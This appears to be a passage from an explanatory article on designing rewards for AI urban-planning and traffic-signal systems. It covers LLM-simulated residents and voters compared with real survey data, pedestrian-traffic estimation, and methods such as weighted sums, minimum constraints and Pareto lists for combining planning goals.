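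4. A reinforcement learning system assigns a use to each plot. The language model suggests suitable uses, which makes the system more likely to choose them.
5. The language model then plays a resident, a property developer and a government department, and grades the plan in each role. The average grade is the satisfaction score.

The reward sums five equally weighted scores: satisfaction, access to services within 500 metres, green land, business land and equity. The green and business scores measure progress towards the targets and stop rising once the plan meets them. Two residents could both ask for "high" coverage and get the same target, even if one wanted a third of the land as parks and the other would be happy with 15%.

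The equity score has a more serious flaw. It compares the home closest to a school or hospital with the home farthest from one, and rewards a small gap. Suppose one home is 100 metres from the only hospital and another is 900 metres away. Moving the hospital to 900 metres from both raises the equity score by 0.32, if schools and hospitals count equally, and lowers the service score by 0.10. The total reward goes up, although one home is now farther from the hospital and the other is no closer.

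The table shows the main results for Hepingli.

| Plan | Services | Green | Business | Equity | Satisfaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing layout | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 2.51 |
| Random uses | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 2.59 |
| Language model alone | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 3.30 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 0.45 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 3.44 |
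| Intelli-Planner | 0.49 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 3.63 |

Intelli-Planner also had the highest total in the other two test areas, in Chicago and Madrid. Its totals were 27% to 45% above those of the existing layouts. But in all three cities, assigning uses at random also beat the existing layout. Yong and colleagues suggest that decades-old plans may not match current goals. The existing layouts may also serve purposes the scores leave out, as New York's open streets may do.

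Intelli-Planner did badly on access on foot in Hepingli, even though the reward included it. On average, it put 49% of services within 500 metres of homes, while the language model alone put 84% within that distance. Its gains on the other goals, mainly green land, more than made up for this in the total.

Intelli-Planner's plan nevertheless had a higher simulated satisfaction score, probably because the simulated resident is prompted to judge whether the proportion of land for each use meets daily needs. A plan can have the right proportion of shops but put them all far from someone's home. The resident is also only one of three roles in one of five scores, so their opinion makes up at most a fifteenth of the maximum reward.

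Other researchers simulate many more people than Yong and colleagues, who used three roles partly to save money. Zhou, Lin and Li (2024), in *Large language model empowered participatory urban planning*, describe a system that takes account of 1,000 distinct interests. They argue that simulated residents cost little and make plans more adjustable and inclusive than earlier automated tools could. In *Large Language Model for Participatory Urban Planning* (Zhou, 2024), a simulated planner drafts a layout, some of the simulated residents discuss it while others listen, and the planner revises it in response.

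### A simulated vote on buses and driving

A vote is another way to combine preferences. Yan, Dai and Nie (2025), in *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making*, simulated referendums on how to pay for buses. A language model represented each of Chicago's 77 community areas and 88 neighbourhoods in Houston. The 27 policies on the ballot were every combination of three bus fares, three sales taxes and three fees for driving.

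A conventional travel model first estimated travel times and costs under each policy. The researchers gave these estimates to the language model and asked it to consider how each policy would affect the community's income, spending and access to places, then rank up to five policies. They combined the rankings by instant-runoff voting. If no policy has a majority of first choices, the one with the fewest is eliminated and its votes pass to the next choice on those ballots, until one policy has a majority.

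The travel model also ranked the policies itself, by the total benefit to all travellers and by the benefit to the worst-off traveller.

| City and method | Sales tax | Bus fare | Fee per car trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, highest total benefit | 1.5% | $0.75 | $0.50 |
| Chicago, best for the worst-off traveller | 1.5% | $0.75 | $1.00 |
| Chicago, vote using GPT-4o | 1.0% | $0.75 | $0.50 |
| Chicago, vote using Claude 3.5 (most frequent winner) | 0.5% | $0.75 | $0.50 |
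| Houston, best on both measures | 1.5% | $0.75 | $1.00 |
| Houston, vote using GPT-4o | 0.5% | $0.75 | $1.00 |

Yan and colleagues conclude that the simulated voters' priorities were broadly similar to the travel model's results. Low fares did well in both, but the voters were notably more averse to tax and always favoured a lower sales tax. The study also found sensible patterns in the voters' rankings. For example, poorer communities tended to oppose higher taxes and fares, and with GPT-4o, communities where fewer households had cars favoured higher fees for drivers.

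But the winning tax in Chicago depended on which company's language model cast the votes. GPT-4o also chose the same winners, equally often, whether it voted as a single average Chicagoan or represented 77 communities with local data about each. So the final result showed little sign of the diversity the simulation was meant to capture.

The ballot also limited what the simulated communities could ask for. None of the 27 policies concerns sidewalks, crossings or open streets, and the travel model includes only buses and cars, so a vote could not add walking to the city's goals.

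### What newer planning systems score

Han, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Powered Intelligent Urban Agents*, describe reinforcement learning systems as heavily dependent on the task they were trained for, and language models as more adaptable. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CityPlanner*, use this adaptability to handle three planning tasks with one system. A language model reads files about an area, writes a plan, runs a program that scores it and revises the plan. The model's training reward is the program's score, with a penalty for plans that break the rules.

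For land use, the score is

0.6 × requirements met + 0.3 × service coverage − 0.2 × cost ratio − penalties

The requirements are the number of plots for each use, and service coverage is the share of demand the plan serves. For roads, the program first checks whether the network connects all the places that need access, then rewards shorter distances and subtracts a penalty for cost. For charging stations, it scores coverage, distance, service time and cost.

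CityPlanner had the best or joint-best score in eight of nine combinations of task and problem size. A language model may well have learned that people need safe crossings and dislike losing local shops, but this training does not reward it for using that knowledge. The table compares what the three planning systems' land-use scores cover.

| Goal | Zheng and colleagues | Intelli-Planner | CityPlanner |
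|---|---|---|---|
| Access to services | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Parks and open space | Yes | Yes | Only through the required number of plots |
| Cost | No | No | Yes |
| Residents' opinions | No | Simulated | No |
| Land ownership and displacement | No | No | No |
| How many people walk | No | No | No |

Zhang and colleagues used only public map data, with no demographic profiles or land-ownership records, which they say protects privacy. As a result, the score can't reflect whether the people who gain from a plan are rich or poor, or whose land the plan would use.

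### Simulated residents compared with real ones

In a small check of Intelli-Planner's simulated opinions, Yong and colleagues asked planning experts and ordinary residents whether they endorsed the language model's reasoning in 50 samples. The ratings matched exactly 84% of the time for experts and 86% for residents. The reasoning therefore seemed sensible to the people who read it, but the residents of Hepingli might want a different plan if they were asked without seeing a model's answer. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how well their simulated votes match real opinion and suggest comparing them with surveys.

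*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) made this kind of comparison for housing. It used a survey in which 843 Americans rated their support for affordable housing two miles from home and an eighth of a mile from home. Eight language models answered the same questions while playing renters and homeowners from different political parties.

Real people's support fell when the housing was closer, and it fell more among owners than renters. The table shows how much more it fell among owners, on a four-point scale, for real people and for Qwen 2.5 14B, the model that matched them most closely.

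| Group | Real respondents | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | −0.194 | −0.181 |
| Republicans | −0.335 | −0.044 |
| Independents | −0.326 | −0.500 |
| Average of the three | −0.285 | −0.242 |

The average looks accurate because the errors for Republicans and Independents partly cancel out. A planner relying on the model would conclude that Republican owners and renters reacted almost identically to nearby housing, when the difference between them was larger than among Democrats.

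The model also made people within each group too similar. In a typical group, the variance of its answers was a tenth of that among real people. In at least half of the groups, another model, Phi-4, gave identical answers for every member. These simulations would miss a minority within a group even if they got the group's average right.

In a test of how earlier questions affect the answers, Mistral 7B often failed to give a usable response. The only simulated people with complete answers under all four conditions were Democrats, so leaving out those with failed responses would have removed the other two political groups from the study.

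How researchers prompt a model can also change its answer. When Cai and colleagues had three models explain their reasons before answering, 21% to 35% of the answers differed from those given without an explanation. Yan and colleagues' simulated voters also had to reason before they voted, so a different prompt might have produced a different winner.

*LLM Voting* (2024) compared language models with people in an experiment on participatory budgeting, where residents vote on how to spend public money. It reports that the models' votes were less diverse than people's and more influenced by cost. Giving the models personal profiles brought their preferences on some topics closer to people's but made their votes more self-interested than those of the real voters. The low taxes in the simulated referendums may therefore reflect a tendency of language models as much as the wishes of residents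 in Chicago or Houston.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reviews such tests and describes a larger comparison involving 3,200 people with 16 different identities. That comparison found that language models can misportray groups and understate the differences within them.

These results come mainly from older or smaller models. The eight models Cai and colleagues tested had 7 to 14 billion parameters, and far stronger ones that now exist may imitate people better. But accuracy didn't rise steadily with size among the eight, so a city shouldn't assume that a newer model imitates people accurately. It would need to test the model against its own residents, group by group.

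### The case for simulated residents

Supporters can fairly reply that real consultation also has serious faults. Yan and colleagues point out that surveys and hearings are slow and expensive, and that their results are often unconnected to the models planners use. Public meetings also attract only some residents. Planning with a simulated resident that mentions the need for a local clinic may be better than planning that consults nobody.

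Cai and colleagues accept a limited version of this argument. They think language models could help draft survey questions, explore possible policies and predict the direction of an average response, but should not replace surveys or interviews. That seems right for choosing a reward function. A city could use simulated residents to suggest goals it has overlooked, then ask real residents which of them matter.

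Another reply is that voting can correct for poor simulations. *Generative AI voting* (2024) claims in its subtitle that "fair collective choice is resilient to LLM biases and inconsistencies". A good voting rule may well limit the effect of scattered errors, but it can't restore a concern that every simulated voter fails to mention, such as a missing curb ramp that only wheelchair users would notice.

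### Preferences that disappear when combined

Even if residents' preferences are accurate, a city can overlook how strong they are when it combines them. Suppose ten communities of equal size vote on a lower sales tax that would mean fewer buses. Six would each gain the equivalent of $1 a week per person, and four that depend on buses would each lose $5. The lower tax wins by six votes to four, although the total losses are more than three times the gains. Ranked ballots record which policy each community prefers but not how much it stands to lose.

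Adding up gains and losses would save the buses in this case. But if only one community depended on them, the lower tax would come out ahead, $9 to $5, and that community would lose under either method. To protect it, the city would need to guarantee a minimum level of bus service, whatever the vote or the total.

Real disagreements about streets can be just as sharp. In *Negotiative Alignment*, Mushkani, Berard and Koseki (2025) worked with 35 Montreal residents, including wheelchair users, older people and LGBTQIA2+ people. Twelve of the residents rated photographs of 20 streets from 1 to 4. Some LGBTQIA2+ participants gave one street, Rue Commune, a 4 for accessibility, while wheelchair users gave it a 1. Those two ratings average 2.5, the same as for a street that everyone finds mediocre. The average hides the barrier for wheelchair users, much as an average walking time can hide a few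 people's longer walk.

Discussion settled some disagreements about facts, such as whether a street had a ramp. Other disagreements persisted because people had different needs. Mushkani and colleagues therefore propose keeping a separate set of preferences for each group and adjusting the groups' weights through repeated negotiation, which resembles revising the reward at intervals. The ratings come from groups of only two people, and the study had no comparison group of majority residents. The study supports reporting results by group more strongly than it supports any particular set of weights.

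Even if wheelchair users secured a high weight for accessibility, that weight would have no effect unless the planning system's map included kerbs, slopes and ramps.

### Helping real people to state their goals

Language models can also help residents take part themselves. In *Beyond the Townhall*, Hausladen, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026) asked 200 online participants to act as citizens voting on a street redesign adapted from a real project in Lausanne. The plan added bike lanes, benches and greenery and removed parking spaces. Some participants learned about it from text and pictures, and others from a narrated 360-degree video.

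Everyone then talked to two chatbots. One answered factual questions using the city's planning documents, and the other encouraged people to consider trade-offs and other points of view. People who had watched the video remembered more about the project and more often mentioned who would benefit from it.

The participants were acting as citizens of an invented city, so their votes don't show what people in Lausanne want. But a city could use the same method with its own residents before choosing a reward function. Hausladen and colleagues also let participants write their own proposals, so a resident could name a goal that planners had left out, such as a safe place to cross.

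## Adding pedestrian use to the reward: four methods on one example

Witter and Rosenblatt suggest adding pedestrian use to their reward. To do this, a city would need an estimate of how many people would use each street after it closed to cars, and a rule for weighing that number against traffic and collisions. The estimate is hard to make because cities count pedestrians on few streets and closing a street changes how many people use it.

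### Predicting foot traffic on uncounted streets

New York now has estimates of pedestrian traffic for all its sidewalks. MIT News' *I'm walking here!* (2026) describes the model behind them, which Andres Sevtsuk and colleagues calibrated with the city's 2018 and 2019 counts from up to 1,000 sidewalk segments. In the evening peak, the average segment has 1,697 pedestrians an hour in Midtown, 656 in Greenwich Village and 227 in East Harlem. The model also gives crashes per pedestrian. Times Square has many crashes but is relatively safe for each person walking there, and the Manhattan model's collision term can't capture this difference between total crashes and individual risk.

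*We shape our buildings, but do they then shape us?* (Sevtsuk, Basu and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of Melbourne, explains how such a model works. The model starts with the places people walk between, such as homes, jobs, stations and shops. The number of walks from each place depends on how many people live or work there and falls with distance to the destination. The model spreads the walks over every route up to 15% longer than the shortest one, adds up the walks on each street and adjusts the totals to match counts from pedestrian sensors.

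The researchers calibrated the model on counts from June 2014 and used it to predict those of June 2015. It explained 74% to 82% of the variation in counts with adjustments for each sensor's location, and 53% to 57% without them. The lower figures are the relevant ones for most streets, which have no sensor and therefore no adjustment. Even those figures may be too high, because the model was tested on the same sensors used to calibrate it.

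*Estimating Pedestrian Volumes from GIS-Derived Built-Environment Features* (Golchin, Rekabdar and colleagues, 2026) used hand counts from only 101 intersections in Portland, Oregon. The best model used 20 features, including fitness-app records, distance to the city centre and shop floor area. Its predictions were off by 52% on average, versus 66% for a conventional statistical model. The counted intersections were mostly downtown or near city projects, so the errors could be larger elsewhere.

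*PedNStream* (2026) simulates how crowds move through a network of sidewalks. In a simulation of 46,501 pedestrians in the centre of Delft, congestion built up at the central bridge and on one main road. But the number of pedestrians was an input, so the simulator can't predict how many people a new open street would attract.

### How opening a street changes its use

A model calibrated on ordinary streets may miss the effect of removing cars. Evidence from Joseph and colleagues suggests that open streets can draw extra visitors. At Times Square, the number of people sitting or standing rose far more steeply after the 2009 closures than the number walking through, so a forecast of passers-by would have missed most of the people who stayed.

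Current foot traffic is still a useful guide. Sevtsuk and colleagues note that some shared-street trials during the pandemic attracted fewer people than expected, partly because cities had chosen streets where few people walked.

To estimate the effect of closing streets to cars, a city could count the people on them before and after the closure and compare the change with that on similar streets that stayed open to cars. It should also count people on neighbouring streets. Otherwise, a plan would earn a reward for attracting people who had only moved from the next block.

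### Choosing streets by their sidewalks

In *Planning for sustainable Open Streets in pandemic cities* (2020), Rhoads, Solé-Ribalta and colleagues chose streets to close using only sidewalk widths and the way sidewalks and roads connect, so they didn't need counts. They treated sidewalks below a certain width as unusable so that people could keep 1.5 metres apart. They published a journal version, *A sustainable strategy for Open Streets in (post)pandemic cities*, in 2021.

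Their procedure goes through the sidewalks one by one, starting with the narrowest. For each, it either blocks the sidewalk or closes the road beside it to cars, choosing the option that would cut off less of the affected network from the rest. It breaks ties at random, with odds that favour keeping roads that are part of many of the quickest driving routes.

When sidewalks had to be at least 5 metres wide and no roads were closed, New York's sidewalk network broke into disconnected pieces. With some roads closed, 70% of the sidewalk network and over 90% of the road network stayed connected, but average driving times rose by up to half.

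That is a large burden on drivers for a plan that doesn't count walkers. The procedure treats a narrow sidewalk on an empty street the same as one outside a busy school. It also never closes a street whose sidewalks are all wider than 5 metres, however crowded they are. Connected sidewalks are a sensible goal, but they are only a proxy for pedestrian use.

### One weighted total

Suppose a city can close only one of four streets and has predicted the effects of closing each. The first score in the table combines the improvements in traffic and collisions. The second is pedestrian use after the closure, with 1.0 meaning 2,000 people a day.

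The simplest way to include pedestrians is to multiply their score by a weight, w, and add it to the rest:

reward = traffic and collision benefit + w × pedestrian use

Training then works as before, because each action still earns a single number.

| Street | Traffic and collision benefit | Pedestrian use | Total, w = 0.5 | Total, w = 1 | Total, w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.55 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
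| B | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.35 | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| C | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| D | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.4 |

Without a pedestrian term, A wins. B wins once the weight exceeds 0.83, and C wins once it exceeds 2.33.

No weight gives D the highest score, although officials might well see it as a good compromise. It has four times A's pedestrian use and keeps 80% of A's traffic benefit. But its pedestrian use is halfway between A's and B's, so to score highest at any weight it would need a traffic benefit above 1.25, the midpoint of A's and B's traffic benefits.

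A small change in the weight can also change the plan. At a weight of 0.8, the system closes A, which 200 people a day would use, but at 0.9 it closes B, which 1,400 would use. Forecast errors can also change which option is best. At a weight of 1, B scores only 0.1 higher than the next best option, so if its true pedestrian use were 15% lower than predicted, A and D would both be better choices. The average forecast error in Portland was more than three times that large.

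Designers often adjust weights after watching what the trained system does. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their driving rewards by trial and error. A higher pedestrian weight can even make pedestrians wait longer, as the Manchester experiments showed.

Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every goal in money so that designers can add the terms without weights. A council might find it easier to debate the dollar value of an extra walker than a weight of 0.83. But the council would have to choose that value, and D would still never win because the reward would remain a sum.

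A city can also adjust its signals as its priorities change. Van Elsué's master's thesis, *Enhancing Traffic Light Control* (2025), tested this in a simulation of Almelo in the Netherlands. Controllers at individual intersections learned to reduce waiting, while a network-wide controller periodically updated their settings to serve broader policy goals. The thesis has separate indicators for pedestrians, cyclists, noise and equity. Reinforcement learning cut waiting times by 20% to 35% and emissions by over 10%. A city using such a system should watch the pedestrian indicator separately from the overall score.

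### A minimum for pedestrian use

The city could require pedestrian use of at least 0.3 instead of choosing a weight, and then maximise the traffic and collision benefit. This rules out A. Of the remaining streets, D has the highest benefit, so the city closes D.

Constrained reinforcement learning trains a policy to meet such a requirement. A common method has three steps:

1. Train the policy with a small weight on pedestrian use.
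2. Raise the weight if pedestrian use is below the minimum, and lower it if use is above the minimum.
3. Continue training and adjusting until the results settle.

In this example, the method doesn't find D. At a low weight it chooses A, which falls short of the minimum, so the weight rises. Once the weight passes 0.83, the method switches to B, which exceeds the minimum, so the weight falls. It alternates between A and B because it still maximises a weighted sum at every step.

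This may be acceptable if the city is closing many streets. Two streets like A for every one like B give an average pedestrian use of 0.3 and an average traffic benefit of 1.33, which is better than D's 1.2. But two-thirds of the open streets would be nearly empty. If the city wants every open street to meet the minimum, the program should remove any closure that fails it from the available actions. That is easy with a forecast for each street, but harder when the number of people on one street depends on which others are open.

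The main weakness of a minimum is that the result depends on where the city sets it. The choice is B at 0.5 and C at 0.8, and no street qualifies above 1.0. The method also gives no credit for exceeding the minimum. If D and another street had the same traffic benefit, the method would rank them equally even if the other street had twice as many walkers.

Forecast errors are a problem here too. D's predicted use is 0.4, so it would miss the minimum of 0.3 if the forecast were more than a third too high. A cautious city might require a predicted use of at least 0.6, so that a street would still reach 0.3 if its forecast were twice the true figure. The choice would then change from D to B.

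### A list of trade-offs for officials

Multi-objective reinforcement learning gives each action one score for traffic and collisions and a separate score for pedestrian use. Training produces a set of policies. The program discards a policy if another does at least as well on every goal and better on at least one, and keeps the rest, which are called non-dominated.

All four streets are non-dominated, so the program would give officials the whole list, and they could see the cost of each step towards more pedestrian use:

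| Change of street | Extra people a day | Traffic and collision benefit lost |
|---|---|---|
| From A to D | 600 | 0.3 |
| From D to B | 600 | 0.2 |
| From B to C | 600 | 0.7 |

A council that saw this table might well choose B, because gaining another 600 people would mean giving up more than three times as much as gaining the previous 600. It could decide this without first agreeing on a weight.

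Some programs build the list by training with many different weights. They would find A, B and C but miss D, because no choice of weights gives D the highest weighted sum. Officials should ask how a program made its list before assuming it contains every reasonable compromise.

The list also gets longer as a city adds goals. If plans' scores on ten goals were unrelated, one plan would beat another on all ten only about once in a thousand comparisons. Almost no plans would drop off the list, so officials might have hundreds to read.

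*Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* (2024) presents a method that favours more equal results. It applies the method to designing transport lines in Xi'an and Amsterdam, with up to ten objectives. Each objective is the travel demand that a line meets for one group of residents. The paper reports both the total demand met and how evenly the line serves the groups.

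Lorenz dominance compares plans by adding up their scores from the lowest upwards. For the four streets, it compares the lower of the two scores, and then the sum of both.

| Street | Lower score | Sum of both scores |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| B | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| C | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| D | 0.4 | 1.6 |

B is highest in both columns, so it is the only street left. The rule makes sense for groups of residents, because their scores share a unit. It is harder to justify for traffic and walking, where the result depends on having 1.0 stand for 2,000 people. If 1.0 stood for 4,000 people, every pedestrian score would halve, and A and D would be back on the list.

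### Asking people to rank plans before training

Knox and colleagues recommend checking a reward before using it. The designer picks pairs of outcomes where people clearly agree which is better, calculates the total reward for each outcome, and changes the reward if it ranks any pair the wrong way round. This check exposed the driving rewards that ranked a crash above staying parked.

Suppose a panel of residents compares the four streets and prefers B to A, B to C and D to A. The reward ranks B above A if the weight is above 0.83, B above C if it is below 2.33, and D above A if it is above 1. Any weight between 1 and 2.33 therefore matches all three preferences.

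Suppose instead that the panel prefers D to both A and B. D beats A only if the weight is above 1, and it beats B only if the weight is below 0.67. No weight meets both conditions, so the city knows before any training that a weighted sum can't match the panel's preferences. The city could try a minimum requirement instead.

A stricter version of the check measures how much risk a reward allows. Knox and colleagues calculated the crash rate at which each of nine driving rewards would score driving and staying parked equally. None required driving more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. A city could similarly calculate how many extra collisions its reward would allow in exchange for 500 more walkers a day, and ask residents whether they would accept that trade.

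Knox and colleagues also warn against counting the same outcome twice. If a city included both pedestrian use and shop visits in the reward, it would count many of the same people twice.

The ranking check works only for the plans people see. On the simulated highway, ranking by average speed gave sensible results for ordinary driving, but it also favoured stopping cars on the ramp indefinitely, which no one would have thought to include in a sample. A city should therefore add some extreme plans to the sample and repeat the check on the plans training produces.

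### A carbon-dioxide reward that failed in training

A reward can rank plans correctly and still train a poor policy. In *Challenges in Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-based Traffic Signal Control*, Schumacher, Adriano and Giese (2023) wanted to reduce carbon dioxide emissions at a simulated intersection. They trained one controller with a reward for low emissions and others with rewards for different traffic measures. The controller rewarded for low emissions stopped improving after the first simulated hour, and a controller rewarded for vehicle speed ended up with lower emissions.

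The table shows how closely each reward tracked emissions during training. A correlation of −1 means that emissions always fell when the reward rose.

| Reward based on | Correlation with emissions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions | −1.00 | Stopped improving early, at a high level of emissions |
| Queue length | −0.36 | Some reduction |
| Speed | −0.83 | Low emissions |
| Braking | 0.51 | No reduction |
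| Queue length and braking | −0.89 | Lowest emissions |

Schumacher and colleagues distinguish two properties of a reward. A reward is expressive if it rises as emissions fall, and informative if training gets close to the best score any of their controllers achieved on it. The emissions reward was perfectly expressive but not informative. The braking reward was informative, but a higher score came with higher emissions. One possible reason is that cars stuck in a queue don't brake, but their engines keep running.

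Queue length and braking worked best with equal weights, although neither worked well alone. Combining queue length with speed worked well only when queue length had little or no weight. The researchers say they can't yet predict which combinations will succeed. They trained each controller for only about 30 simulated hours, so the emissions reward might have done better with longer training.

Mundane, Manoharan and Singh (2026), in *Momentum Based Reward Design for Low Emission Traffic Signal Control*, also got their lowest emissions from a reward for speed. In a test, it led to 14.3 kg of carbon dioxide, compared with 16.2 to 28.4 kg for rewards based on waiting times or queues. Each figure is an average of only three training runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

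Their results for waiting times give an even clearer example of training failure. One reward was the waiting time with a minus sign, and vehicles waited 320 seconds on average. Another was the fall in waiting time since the previous decision, and vehicles waited 4.4 seconds. Yet the two rewards rank policies in the same order. Adding up the falls in waiting time cancels most of the terms, as it did for the Manhattan reward, and leaves

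total reward for falls in waiting = W₀ + (1 − γ) × total reward for waiting

Here W₀ is the waiting time at the start, which is the same for every policy, and γ is the discount factor. Apart from a small leftover term at the end of each run, a policy that does better on one reward must also do better on the other. The large difference in waiting times therefore came from training, not from the goals in the reward.

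The failed controller seems to have given one road a green light nearly all the time. Only 381 vehicles got through, compared with 656 under the better reward. The 381 vehicles had the shortest average journey of any method, 22.6 seconds, probably because the average leaves out vehicles still waiting. The paper lists a maximum green time of 50 seconds, which should have prevented the near-constant green light, so the simulator may not have enforced that limit. A limit meant to protect pedestrians would also fail if the software didn't enforce it.

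Knox and colleagues recommend first writing a reward for the real goals and keeping any training aid separate. Rewarding reductions in waiting time is a safe aid because it doesn't change how policies rank. Replacing an emissions reward with a speed reward is riskier because the two may rank policies differently on another road.

A city that added pedestrian use to its reward could test for this kind of failure by training one system with the new term and one without, then scoring both on the full reward. If the system trained without the term scored higher, the problem would be in the training. The city should then change the training method or train for longer before changing the weight.

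### A goal that nobody listed

Suppose street B has the only step-free place where a car can drop off patients at a dialysis clinic. Neither score in the example includes this. The weighted sum selects B at a weight of 1, a minimum of 0.5 also selects B, and Lorenz dominance leaves only B. A panel that saw only the two scores might choose B too.

Ranking plans gives a city the best chance of noticing the problem, but only if the panel sees the streets or a detailed map and includes someone who knows the clinic. Once somebody mentions the drop-off point, the city can add it to the reward or rule out closing B. Until then, adding more weights, limits or trade-offs won't help, because they cover only goals that someone has already named.

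Keeping the learned plan close to a baseline policy would help only if the city had tended to keep streets like B open to cars in the past.
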